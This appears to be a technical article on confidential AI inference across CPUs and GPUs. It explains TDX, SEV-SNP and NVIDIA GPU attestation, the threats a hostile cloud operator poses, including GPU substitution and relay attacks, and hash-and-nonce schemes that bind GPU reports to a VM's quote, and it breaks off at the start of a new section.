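# Linking CPU and GPU attestation in distributed AI inference, and protecting the data that moves between them

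## The path of a prompt and what has to be proved about it

Confidential inference means running an AI model on someone else's computers so that their operator can neither read nor alter what passes between the user and the model. It relies on protections in both the CPU and the GPU. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the rest of the computer (the host). Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. GPU confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper chips, blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory and protects the traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM. Each chip can also provide attestation, which is proof of what it is and what it has loaded, in a report signed with a key rooted in the hardware.

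A large model runs on many chips, so there are many attestation reports. Someone has to establish that these reports all describe the machines that will handle this particular prompt, and that nobody can tamper with the data as it moves between chips.

Cryptography could in principle protect a prompt without trusted hardware, but it is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential serving on hardware that anyone can buy, cites a system for computing on encrypted data that produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second. Protected CPUs alone are not enough either, because they run short of memory bandwidth on models of 70 billion parameters, according to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). Protected GPUs slow inference much less. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a throughput loss of 1 to 3% on a well-configured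 eight-GPU server, and 30 to 40% with stock serving software. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on this kind of hardware.

### One prompt, two servers

A model with 70 billion parameters might run on two servers, each with eight GPUs and one confidential VM that controls all eight. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 140 GB. One server could hold a copy, since its eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total, but the operator uses two to serve more people. The operator can divide the work by layers, so that the first server runs the early layers and sends its intermediate results, the activations, to the second. Alternatively, the operator can divide it by phase, with one server reading prompts and the other writing answers. Dividing by phase sends the KV cache over the network, which is the attention data the model keeps for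 every token it has processed. The cache needs as much protection as the prompt, because earlier work that *OpenPcc* cites found it sufficient to reconstruct the prompt.

The user's client encrypts the prompt and sends it to the service, where a gateway picks a server. Inside the first confidential VM, the serving software decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens and batches it with other people's prompts. The GPU cannot fetch the batch directly from the VM's memory, so the GPU driver in the VM encrypts the data again and copies it to a bounce buffer in ordinary shared host memory. The GPU pulls the data from the buffer over PCIe, the bus between the CPU and GPU, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The eight GPUs then divide the computation and exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs.

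Sending data to the second server is harder. Network cards in AI clusters normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that GPU confidential mode blocks this on their Blackwell system. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, with a bounce buffer at each end. They describe this route but did not measure it. The answer returns by the same route one token at a time, so a 500-token reply requires about 500 transfers out of the GPU.

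| Stretch | Form of the data | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Client to first confidential VM | Ciphertext, if the encryption ends inside the VM | Network carriers, gateway, host |
| Memory of the confidential VM | Plaintext | Software in the VM; any administrator who can open a session there |
| Shared host memory | Ciphertext, with some control data in the clear | Host operating system, hypervisor, devices |
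| PCIe | As in shared host memory | Host; anyone with a bus analyzer |
| Protected GPU memory | Plaintext | The GPU's own engines and firmware; work that the VM submits |
| NVLink | Plaintext on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell | Anyone who can tap the links or their switches |
| Network between servers | Ciphertext only if the two VMs encrypt it | Both hosts, network cards, switches |
| Second server | As on the first server | The second host, its devices and its administrators |
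| Answer back to the client | Ciphertext, if the encryption starts inside the VM | Host, gateway, network carriers |

Two rows depend on design choices outside the hardware. The first is where the user's encryption ends. Web services commonly end it at a load balancer, which then holds every prompt in plaintext. *OpenPcc* requires it to end at the node that runs the model, and its gateway holds no session keys. The second is who may enter the VM. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to start and manage programs, can open a command session inside a confidential VM and work there as its most privileged user. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the session runs inside the VM. *EnclaveX* therefore releases decryption keys only to an application that has itself passed attestation, and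 disables memory dumps in the VM's kernel.

### Why the GPU cannot read the VM's memory

The CPU gives each confidential VM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller uses it to encrypt everything the VM writes to its private memory. The hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, never holds the key. The CPU also lets devices access only pages the VM has marked as shared. A disk or network card normally reads and writes memory without the CPU's help, and the host controls the devices and could attach a malicious one.

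For disks and network cards this arrangement is tolerable, because the VM encrypts the data first and the device carries ciphertext. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs plaintext in its own memory. The protection must therefore extend to the GPU as well. In GPU confidential mode, a firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, and the GPU's copy engines encrypt whatever leaves it. The keys come from SPDM, a protocol that the driver in the VM uses to authenticate the GPU and agree on secrets with it.

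*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, describes this as memory encryption extended to the GPU. That description could mislead, because the GPU's memory chips hold plaintext, behind a firewall and inside the chip package, while the CPU's hold ciphertext. *C8s* correctly states that the GPU needs a CPU with confidential VMs beside it, and that the CPU is the anchor of trust for the pair. The VM has full authority to configure the GPU, so whoever breaks into the VM also controls the GPU.

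Academic designs came first. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changes to the GPU's command processor and found overheads of 17 to 33% when the new hardware was emulated on NVIDIA GPUs. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presented HIX, which changed the I/O interconnect rather than the GPU but did not defend against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

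### The adversary

In their threat model, Gu and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who may control the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, and who can watch and change the traffic between CPU and GPU. The attacker can also work through the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets technicians administer a server remotely. Such an attacker can replace GPU firmware, detach a GPU, or move it from one confidential VM to another. Schambach and colleagues add a hostile network, on which the attacker can drop, inject, replay or modify any packet.

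Denial of service is out of scope, since an operator can always cut the power. Opening the chip package to probe the connections inside is also out of scope, and Gu and colleagues consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Schambach and colleagues also exclude side channels, meaning leaks through timing, caches and the like.

Sources disagree on whether the threat model covers physical attacks that stop short of opening the chip package. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set the goal of preventing devices inserted into the PCIe bus or the memory bus from leaking data or code. Yet *πCreds* (2026), which builds a credential system on the same kind of hardware, puts physical attacks outside the vendors' threat models and reports that researchers have extracted attestation keys by tapping the memory bus. The damage extends well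 beyond one machine's data, because an attacker with a stolen key can sign a valid report for a computer that protects nothing. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that users must judge the physical setting separately from the attestation. That seems right, because a remote user cannot tell from a valid signature who has physical access to the machine.

### Evidence, measurements and nonces

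*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines seven roles, three of which carry out the attestation exchange. The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and the manufacturer's endorsements, and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result. In the running example, the attesters are the two confidential VMs and the sixteen GPUs, which makes at least eighteen pieces of evidence. The relying party may be the user's client, deciding whether to send a prompt, or the model's owner, deciding whether to release the key to the weights. The verifier may be a program on the user's own device or a third-party service.

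One machine can have several roles. When a confidential VM starts, software inside it usually checks the GPU's report before using the GPU, so the VM is a relying party towards the GPU and an attester towards the user. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar structure in a large router, which they call a composite device. Its main slot, the lead attester, collects the evidence of all the others and passes it on. Each VM can be the lead attester for its eight GPUs. But sending eighteen genuine reports together does not show that the eighteen chips work together. Evidence also has to be tied to the thing it describes. Otherwise, an attacker can present a good machine's evidence on behalf of a bad one, which is called a relay attack.

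Most of the claims in the evidence are measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of firmware, software or configuration that changes if even one bit of the original changes. A match with the reference value shows that the chip loaded the expected code, but not that the code is trustworthy. An outsider can check that only by inspecting the source and rebuilding the same binary from it. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images of its Private Cloud Compute service but not enough source to rebuild them, while Google and Anthropic publish neither binaries nor source for their designs.

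A valid signature does not show that evidence is recent. To rule out old evidence, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable value that the attester must include in what it signs. If the signed evidence contains the nonce, the attester signed it after the verifier chose the nonce. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that the signed values can be much older than the signature, for example hashes taken at boot, and that the attester's state may change the moment after it signs.

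### Four properties

An encrypted block of the prompt passes through shared host memory on its way to a GPU. The host can read the block but can't decrypt it, so the prompt stays confidential.

The host can also flip bits in the encrypted block. Encryption alone would not reveal the change; the GPU would decrypt the block to slightly different data, and the model would answer an altered prompt. Data integrity means that the receiver detects such changes. NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM, which produces a tag along with the ciphertext. Nobody can compute a matching tag for an altered block without the key, and decryption fails with an error if the tag doesn't match.

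Instead of altering a block, the host could replace it with an earlier block and that block's tag. The earlier block is authentic, so checking the tag alone would not detect the replacement. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the GPU link protects freshness and order. Both ends count messages and use the count in the encryption. The receiver uses its own counter rather than any number that arrives with the data, so a replayed or misplaced block fails the check. A nonce can show that attestation evidence is fresh, but it does not protect the thousands of data blocks that follow from replay.

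The last property is the identity of the endpoint. A channel can be secret, tamper-proof and ordered and still lead to the wrong machine. If the user's client agrees on a key with a server that the operator controls, every authentication tag will verify, but the operator can read all the data. The same risk exists between the VM and the GPU inside a server, and between the two servers. Encryption alone cannot prove the endpoint's identity. The proof also requires a binding, which is a cryptographic link between the channel's key and the attestation evidence of the machine that holds the key.

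### What an integrity guarantee would cover

Users care about answers more than about channels. For an answer *y*, an integrity guarantee would let the user conclude that

*y* = *f*(*W*, *x*, *s*, *r*),

where *f* is the named serving code, *W* the weights of the named model, *x* the prompt exactly as the user sent it, *s* the settings, and *r* the random numbers with which the model picks among likely tokens. In plain words, the named model and code processed this prompt, and nobody altered anything on the way.

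Each term can go wrong separately. The CPU measures what the VM boots, but the weights usually load later, so the measured code must check their hash. Otherwise, the operator can swap in a smaller model. If the operator can change the settings, they can also put a hidden instruction before the prompt. Because *r* varies from run to run, comparing two answers to the same question proves little. A false answer still satisfies the guarantee if the named model produced it, and *OpenPcc* explicitly excludes prompt injection, jailbreaking and poisoned data from its threat model.

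The guarantee can survive data passing through memory that the host can write to. If the sender authenticates the data and its position in the sequence under a key that only the two attested endpoints hold, the host can destroy or delay the data but cannot change it unnoticed. Destruction and delay are denial of service, which was already out of scope. Crossing unprotected memory breaks the guarantee only when the data is unauthenticated or is authenticated under any other key.

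Both cases are realistic. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves the command queue's pointers in plaintext in shared memory. A hostile host could use these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands without breaking any encryption, which Gu and colleagues count as a partial threat to execution integrity. A wrong key would be worse and harder to notice. If the confidential VM has agreed on its keys with a device other than the GPU whose report the user checked, every authentication tag still verifies and no error appears in any log.

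## Reading the CPU report and the GPU report

The CPU and GPU reports come from different manufacturers, use different formats and rely on different certificates. A verifier therefore has to validate each one separately before checking whether they belong together.

### Where a TDX quote comes from

A confidential VM on an Intel CPU cannot produce a verifiable quote by itself. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security company CENSUS, traces the process on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs. The VM first requests a local report from the CPU. Only the same machine can check this report, which contains the VM's measurements and 64 bytes that the VM chooses. The VM then passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small protected program that runs outside the VM. The enclave turns the report into a quote and signs it with an attestation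 key, which it derives from a secret in the chip. Intel certifies the Platform Certification Key, which in turn certifies the attestation key.

The verifier checks the quote in this order:

1. It follows the certificates up to Intel's root certificate, confirms that Intel has not revoked any of them, and verifies the signature on the quote.
2. It compares the version numbers of the CPU's microcode and security firmware with a list that Intel publishes. The result is a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".
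3. It confirms that the debug flag is off, because the host can read the memory of a VM in debug mode.
4. It compares two hashes with reference values. MRSEAM covers the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates VMs from the hypervisor. MRTD, the launch measurement, covers the VM's initial memory, which usually means its virtual firmware.
5. It compares the four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, with the values it expects for the rest of the boot.
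6. It looks for its own nonce in the report data field. The same field can carry the hash of a public key, which later ties the user's connection to the VM.

The runtime registers work differently from the launch measurement. Software in the VM cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them, and the CPU then computes

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ *d*),

where *d* is the hash of whatever the software is about to load and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The final value depends on every item and on their order, so nobody can erase an entry by adding another. By convention, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the boot loader and operating system, and RTMR3 is free for applications. In the running example, the serving software could extend RTMR3 with the hash of the 70-billion-parameter model's weights.

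CENSUS tried to predict these values for a standard Ubuntu image. Its prediction for RTMR1 matched. RTMR2 stayed at zero because the image booted without a separate boot loader, and CENSUS did not attempt RTMR0, which is harder to predict. A Google tool reproduced MRTD, but Google had not published the source of the firmware behind it. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module's binary and compare hashes. A user could therefore establish exactly which firmware and module were running, but had to trust Google and Intel about what that code does.

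The verifier must also trust Intel not to forge quotes. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private half of each Platform Certification Key, so it could sign a false quote with a valid certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but none of the checks listed above would detect it.

### The same checks on an AMD CPU

AMD's SEV-SNP needs no quoting enclave. A security processor on the chip signs the report directly, and most of the fields have close equivalents.

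| What the verifier wants to know | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Attestation key, certified through the Platform Certification Key up to Intel's root | Chip key (VCEK), certified through an intermediate key up to AMD's root |
| Firmware versions | Version numbers, which Intel's list turns into a status | Version numbers, for which the verifier sets its own minimum |
| Debug access | Debug bit in the VM's attributes | Debug bit in the guest policy |
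| Initial contents | MRTD | Launch measurement |
| Later boot stages | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | No equivalent registers |
| Data chosen by the VM | 64-byte report data field | 64-byte report data field |

The lack of extendable registers matters most in practice. To compensate, an operator can include the hashes of the kernel and its startup files in the launch measurement, so that a single value covers them all. The operator can instead use a virtual TPM, an emulated security chip that has extendable registers, but the verifier then needs proof that the virtual TPM also runs where the host cannot alter it.

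### Accepting an out-of-date CPU

A quote can pass every cryptographic check and still come from a CPU with known vulnerabilities. The "OutOfDate" status means that Intel has published microcode or firmware security fixes that the machine lacks. OpenPcc accepts CPUs with this status.

There are practical reasons to be lenient. With a strict check, every unpatched server would fail as soon as Intel raised the baseline, and patching can mean taking servers out of service. Updates can also go wrong. When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified, the VM's kernel crashed.

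Gu and colleagues cite twelve works, some of them security reviews, that uncovered flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. The remedy for such flaws is prompt firmware and microcode updates, but the operator, whom attestation should guard against, decides when to install them. If the verifier accepts an "OutOfDate" status indefinitely, a hostile operator can keep a server on a version with a published attack. It would be safer for the verifier to accept that status only for a fixed number of days after Intel publishes a fix.

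### Checking a GPU

NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at boot from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key certifies this attestation key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so a GPU that boots altered firmware should not be able to sign as if it had booted the original.

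Gu and colleagues followed a verifier through the whole check on an H100:

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver in the VM supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy and checks the signatures along the chain.
3. It asks NVIDIA's online revocation service about the status of each certificate.
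4. It fetches the report from the GPU and checks the signature against the attestation certificate.
5. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the GPU's boot firmware). For each, it downloads a reference manifest, NVIDIA's signed list of permitted hashes, and checks the signature.
6. It compares the report's measurements, which fill 64 records, with the permitted values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

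If everything matches, software in the VM can switch the GPU to its ready state, and the GPU starts to accept work.

The records cover firmware and selected configuration settings. NVIDIA did not try to measure the GPU's entire state, which is too large and variable for anyone to publish expected values for it. A match also does not show that the firmware is recent. The verifier chooses the manifest by the version in the report, so an old release will match its manifest unless NVIDIA has revoked it. The policy therefore needs to set minimum firmware versions here too.

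Revocation matters more for GPU certificates than for most others. In a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs published by Intel (2026), the device certificates expire on the last day of the year 9999, while the certificates behind the manifests expire in 2027. If a GPU's key leaks, NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate because it won't expire soon enough to help. The host controls the VM's network connection and can block the revocation query, so a verifier that accepts a GPU when it gets no answer would accept a revoked one. The host could also replay an old favourable answer, so the verifier puts a nonce in its query and checks that the answer contains it. Intel's sample includes this check.

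The ready state cannot replace these checks, because a startup script that looks only at the ready flag would accept a GPU in developer mode. This mode enables the performance counters, which NVIDIA otherwise disables because they can leak information about a workload. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a GPU in developer mode has its ready flag set from the start, even though its attestation fails. CENSUS found that the attestation report does not include the ready state.

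NVIDIA extended attestation to the four NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs in an eight-GPU Hopper server, so there are switch reports to check as well. If the running example uses H100s, each of the two servers has one CPU quote, eight GPU reports and four switch reports, for a total of 26 pieces of evidence.

### Why the verifier brings its own root certificate

A root certificate is self-signed, so no higher authority vouches for it. Anyone can create one in NVIDIA's name and issue a complete chain of certificates beneath it. If the verifier took the root from the driver, a malicious driver could supply a fake root and a fake GPU, and every signature would verify. The verifier must therefore get the genuine root some other way. The same applies to Intel's and AMD's roots and to the separate root for NVIDIA's manifests.

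This defence can fail when the verifier runs inside the VM, because the driver is part of the VM's kernel, and a malicious kernel component can alter any program in the VM, including the verifier and its stored root. The user therefore needs evidence from the CPU that the VM loaded the right driver.

### What the reports leave out

The GPU's report does not supply that evidence. CENSUS examined what the GPU signs and found that it covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. NVIDIA's naming can obscure this, since one of the two manifests is called the "driver" manifest and the result includes a driver version. A compromised driver could tamper with the key exchange between the VM and the GPU while the GPU's report remained valid. CENSUS concludes that the CPU side must attest to the driver, for example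 through a read-only disk image whose hash the boot process checks.

The GPU report also does not cover the model's weights or the kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a startup in which the driver and GPU agree on keys, attestation follows, and programs can run on the GPU only after that. The GPU therefore signs the report before the weights and kernels arrive. A later report would not cover them either, because its records would still be limited to firmware and configuration.

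Intel's sample result also does not identify the VM. It lists the GPU's model and serial identity, its firmware versions, its debug status and the nonce, along with the outcome of each check. The nonce comes from outside the GPU, but the GPU signs any nonce it receives and cannot check who chose it.

The CPU quote can cover the driver, the serving software and, through a runtime register, the weights. It contains no information about any GPU unless software in the VM adds it, either in the report data field or in a runtime register. A valid CPU quote and a valid GPU report therefore don't show that the VM uses that GPU, and verifying this takes a separate step.

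### Who does the checking

The user's own device can check all the raw evidence, which adds the fewest parties to trust. The device still needs certificates and version data from Intel or AMD, and manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. Many services instead check the GPU's evidence inside the VM or send the evidence to a remote verifier, which returns a signed token with the result.

| Where the check runs | Whom the user must trust besides the chip makers |
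|---|---|
| User's device | Nobody, apart from the author of the checking software |
| Inside the confidential VM | The verifier program in the VM, which the CPU quote must cover |
| NVIDIA's remote service | The service and the key that signs its tokens |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's service and, for GPUs, usually NVIDIA's as well |
| Azure Attestation | Microsoft's service |

Checking inside the VM still depends on NVIDIA, because the manifests and revocation responses come from its servers. It adds little for the user to trust, since the verifier is one more program in an image they have to trust anyway. For the GPUs in the running example, checking inside the VM seems the better default, provided that the verifier stops when NVIDIA's servers don't respond.

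Intel Trust Authority checks the CPU quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. It then places NVIDIA's token inside its own. Intel limits a request to eight GPUs, so each of the two servers in the example needs its own request. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which avoids sending the evidence to NVIDIA but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation responses.

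NVIDIA describes its attestation service as checking a bundle that combines the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements, but in Intel's workflow and in CENSUS's tests the service received only the GPU evidence. Anyone who relies on an NVIDIA token should check its claims before assuming that it covers the CPU.

A token can be valid even when its contents are unfavourable, so the recipient has to read the claims in it. Intel's token includes claims about the CPU's version status and the policies that the machine failed to meet. CENSUS also advises comparing the token's fields with the original quote, because otherwise the user is trusting the online service rather than the hardware. During its tests, the company found a bug in Intel's service, which it reported to Intel and cites as proof that the risk is real.

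When the servers run in Azure, Azure Attestation has Microsoft vouching for machines it operates, although attestation is meant to avoid relying on the operator's word. A user who can obtain the raw quote can instead check it against the CPU maker's certificates.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Published accounts conflict on whether the GPU encrypts its protected memory or relies on the firewall alone. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, reported that the H100's memory is unencrypted and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, adds encryption. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a design for hiding model weights within GPU memory, both generations leave this memory unencrypted. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, agree with *CloakLM*. Their company, Tinfoil, runs models on this hardware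 commercially.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that its large data-centre chips keep data in memory as plaintext. The memory of an H100 sits in stacks inside the chip package, and NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted because common probing tools cannot reach it there. For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe new encryption on NVLink but mention none for memory.

NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its traffic to external video memory. They contain no such statement for the H100 or B200. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, and an attacker could tap the wires that connect them to the GPU. The B200 is also a Blackwell GPU, which may have caused some of the confusion about memory encryption.

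*CloakLM* attributes the plaintext to performance, since a model constantly reads its weights from memory and encryption would slow every read. That can't be the whole explanation, because the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its memory even though that memory is several times slower than a B200's. The location of the memory fits the pattern better.

| GPU | Location of memory | Form of the data |
|---|---|---|
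| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Inside the package | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Inside the package | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Separate chips on the board | Ciphertext |
| Rubin | Inside the package | Not specified by NVIDIA |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, protects GPU memory, which could mean that the memory is encrypted or that a firewall blocks access to it. Asad and Grunseid use the same word for the B200, where the protection comes from a firewall. The H100s in the running example hold the weights, prompts and KV cache in memory as plaintext, so an attacker who gets past the firewall or into the chip package can read them.

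## Tying a particular GPU to a particular confidential VM

An operator can pass every check described so far and still read the prompts. Suppose the first server in the running example runs a genuine confidential VM, but its GPUs have confidential mode switched off. The operator keeps eight other H100s in another rack, in confidential mode and with current firmware, and sends the client their reports together with the VM's quote. Every signature verifies and every measurement matches its reference value. A client that checks the reports one by one accepts them, and its prompt goes to GPUs whose memory the host can read.

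This is GPU substitution, a form of relay attack, and it does not require a second machine. The host can move GPUs between confidential VMs, so the borrowed report may come from a GPU that is in the same chassis but now serves another VM. Evidence that the CPU and GPU share a chassis would therefore not be enough. The client needs to know that the VM described in the quote shares its encryption keys with the GPUs described in the reports.

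### The link through the VM's software

On a Hopper server, neither chip signs a statement about the other. Software in the VM makes the link, in this order:

1. The CPU measures the VM's firmware, kernel, GPU driver and verifier program as they load.
2. The driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU and agrees on a shared secret with it.
3. The verifier program asks the GPU for a report and checks it.
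4. If the report passes, software in the VM switches the GPU to its ready state.
5. The client checks the CPU quote and recognises the measured software as a version that always carries out steps 2 to 4. It infers that the GPU passed.

The client may never see a GPU report, in which case its trust in the GPU depends entirely on the CPU quote and on knowing what the measured software does.

Gu and colleagues list the 44 keys that the driver and an H100 derive from the secret in step 2. Of these, 32 protect the copy engines that move bulk data. Anyone who holds the secret can derive all 44 keys, so the CPU quote has to cover the driver.

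The report in step 3 must also come from the GPU at the other end of the session. The host controls the PCIe path, so it could try to answer the driver's key exchange itself and forward only the report request to a genuine GPU. The verifier program would then be checking a GPU that does not hold the session keys. A signature on the key exchange prevents this. Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, describes the GPU as signing its firmware measurement together with its Diffie-Hellman parameters, the public values from which the two sides compute their shared key. The host cannot replace those values without invalidating the signature.

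### Whether the keys or the check come first

Accounts differ on the order of steps 2 and 3. NVIDIA's documents put the session first. The H100 white paper's contents list places secure session establishment before GPU attestation, and an NVIDIA technical post gives the sequence as measured boot, SPDM session and attestation report. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose account also covers Blackwell, give the same order, as do Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the driver's launch sequence on an H100.

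Two other accounts put attestation first. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. In Edgeless Systems' account, the verifier checks the signed measurement and then uses the Diffie-Hellman parameters to agree on a key.

The evidence that the session comes first is stronger. Gu and colleagues observed the driver running, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured performance and took the security design as given. The GPU also cannot determine whether a verifier accepted its certificates. After a successful check, software in the VM changes the ready state, and someone summarizing this briefly could easily describe it as releasing the keys.

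Because of this order, the VM briefly shares keys with a device that nobody has checked. A genuine GPU refuses work until it is in the ready state, but a fake GPU could accept data at any time, so the ready state cannot protect the 70-billion-parameter model's weights from it. The software in the VM must itself hold back the weights and prompts until the check succeeds.

### Putting the GPU reports inside the CPU quote

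With the indirect link, the client cannot enforce its own minimum firmware versions on the GPUs or tell which GPUs the VM uses. It can do both if the VM includes a hash of the GPU reports in its quote. The existing report formats have room for this hash.

Let *n* be a random nonce from the client, and let *pk* be a public key whose private half the VM generated and keeps in its private memory. H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ joins values as before. For each of its eight GPUs, numbered *i* = 1 to 8, the VM computes a separate nonce:

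*n*ᵢ = H("gpu" ‖ *n* ‖ H(*pk*) ‖ *i*)

The result is 32 bytes long, which is the length of nonce that Intel's client software sends to NVIDIA GPUs. GPU *i* returns a signed report *R*ᵢ that contains *n*ᵢ. The VM checks all eight reports and combines them:

*G* = H(H(*R*₁) ‖ H(*R*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*R*₈))

It then fills the 64-byte report data field with

*D* = H(*pk*) ‖ H(*n* ‖ *G*)

and requests a quote. The client receives the quote, *pk* and the eight reports with their certificates. It recomputes *n*ᵢ, *G* and *D*, compares *D* with the quote, and validates each report in the usual way. On a Hopper server, the reports of the four NVSwitch chips can go into *G* as well.

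| Term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| *n* in the GPU nonce | The operator supplies GPU reports from before a firmware downgrade |
| H(*pk*) in the GPU nonce | Reports made for one VM's key also pass for another VM that received the same *n* |
| *i* in the GPU nonce | A single report fills several of the eight places |
| *G* in the report data | The host exchanges the GPU reports on their way to the client |
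| *n* in the report data | The quote's freshness depends entirely on the GPU reports |
| H(*pk*) in the report data | The operator substitutes its own key and reads whatever the client encrypts |

The client must also check that the eight certificates belong to different devices. The index *i* does not prove this, because a single GPU could answer all eight nonces in turn.

More importantly, none of the inputs is secret, so anyone who knows *n* and *pk* can compute *n*ᵢ and have any GPU sign it. The only safeguard against reports from other GPUs is the software in the VM, which requests reports from the GPUs with which it holds SPDM sessions and adds no others to *G*. The formulas prove that particular measured software accepted these eight reports for this client and this key. Whether that software then sends the prompt to the same eight GPUs depends on its code, which the client knows only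 through its measurement.

The VM could reduce this dependence a little by also sending the client each GPU's signed key exchange and hashing it into *G*. The client could then confirm that the GPU that signed the report also signed the key exchange. This would expose a faulty verifier program that checks one GPU while the driver communicates with another, but not malicious software, which could complete a genuine key exchange and then give the session keys to the host.

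On a TDX machine, a runtime register can hold *G* instead:

RTMR3_new = SHA-384(RTMR3_old ‖ SHA-384(*G*))

The register preserves a record of every entry, so if the VM records its GPUs at startup and later attests a replacement, the second entry remains visible. Software can choose new report data for every quote, however. No client has connected at startup, so the GPU nonces must come from elsewhere, for instance from the model's owner, who can supply them before releasing the key to the weights. Extending the register for every new client would change its value each time, and each client would need a log of all earlier entries to interpret it. It seems best to record the GPUs' identities in the register once and use the report data field for each client's nonce. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers, so both the identities and the nonce have to go into the report data field.

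### What a shared nonce proves

A simpler design sends the same nonce to the CPU and the GPU, but matching nonces don't prove that the two belong together, because the host can forward the nonce to another machine. It can give the nonce to the confidential VM on one machine and to a GPU on another, and both will return genuine, fresh reports that contain it. Matching nonces show only that both chips signed their reports after the client chose the nonce.

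*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same weakness between a confidential VM and a TPM, a security chip on the server's motherboard. In a "mix-and-match" attack, a malicious host starts the VM locally and relays every TPM request to an honest machine elsewhere. A verifier that checks only that both attestations contain the same nonce accepts the combination.

A follow-up paper, *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), points out that time limits on simultaneous challenges can reveal long relay paths. A relay to the next rack is much harder to detect because it adds well under a millisecond, while the TPM quotes that Rezabek and colleagues timed took 0.3 seconds or more and varied in duration.

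### Intel's combined token

A composite token puts the attestation results for the CPU and the GPUs into one signed document, so the relying party can check them against a single policy. The token does not by itself show that the components work together.

Intel recommends composite attestation over checking a GPU alone. Its client software collects evidence from the VM and the GPU, which Intel's documentation describes as independent, and NVIDIA's verdict is a separate part of Intel's token. The documentation also allows the GPU to be "local or remote", as long as its driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A procedure that accepts evidence from a GPU on another server cannot establish that the GPU belongs to the VM.

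Intel's sample token for a VM with several GPUs confirms this. The GPU entries share one nonce, and the VM's section contains a different one. No field records that the parts belong together, and the visible part of RTMR3, where an application could have recorded the GPUs, is all zeros. Intel describes the GPU nonce as informational and advises against using it in policies, so a policy that follows this advice won't compare the nonces.

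The token therefore lists the two results without binding them to each other. A service can add the binding itself, because the VM's section has room for data that the VM supplies, such as a public key. If the VM commits to *G* in the quote and sends the client the original GPU reports, the client can check the link by repeating the calculation above. The client then relies on Intel's signature only for the validity of each component.

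*C8s* takes a similar approach for Kubernetes clusters. Each machine's combined report includes the GPU's evidence, which the cluster's verifier checks alongside the CPU measurement. Here too, the measured software in the VM has to link the two.

### A claim that the components are bound

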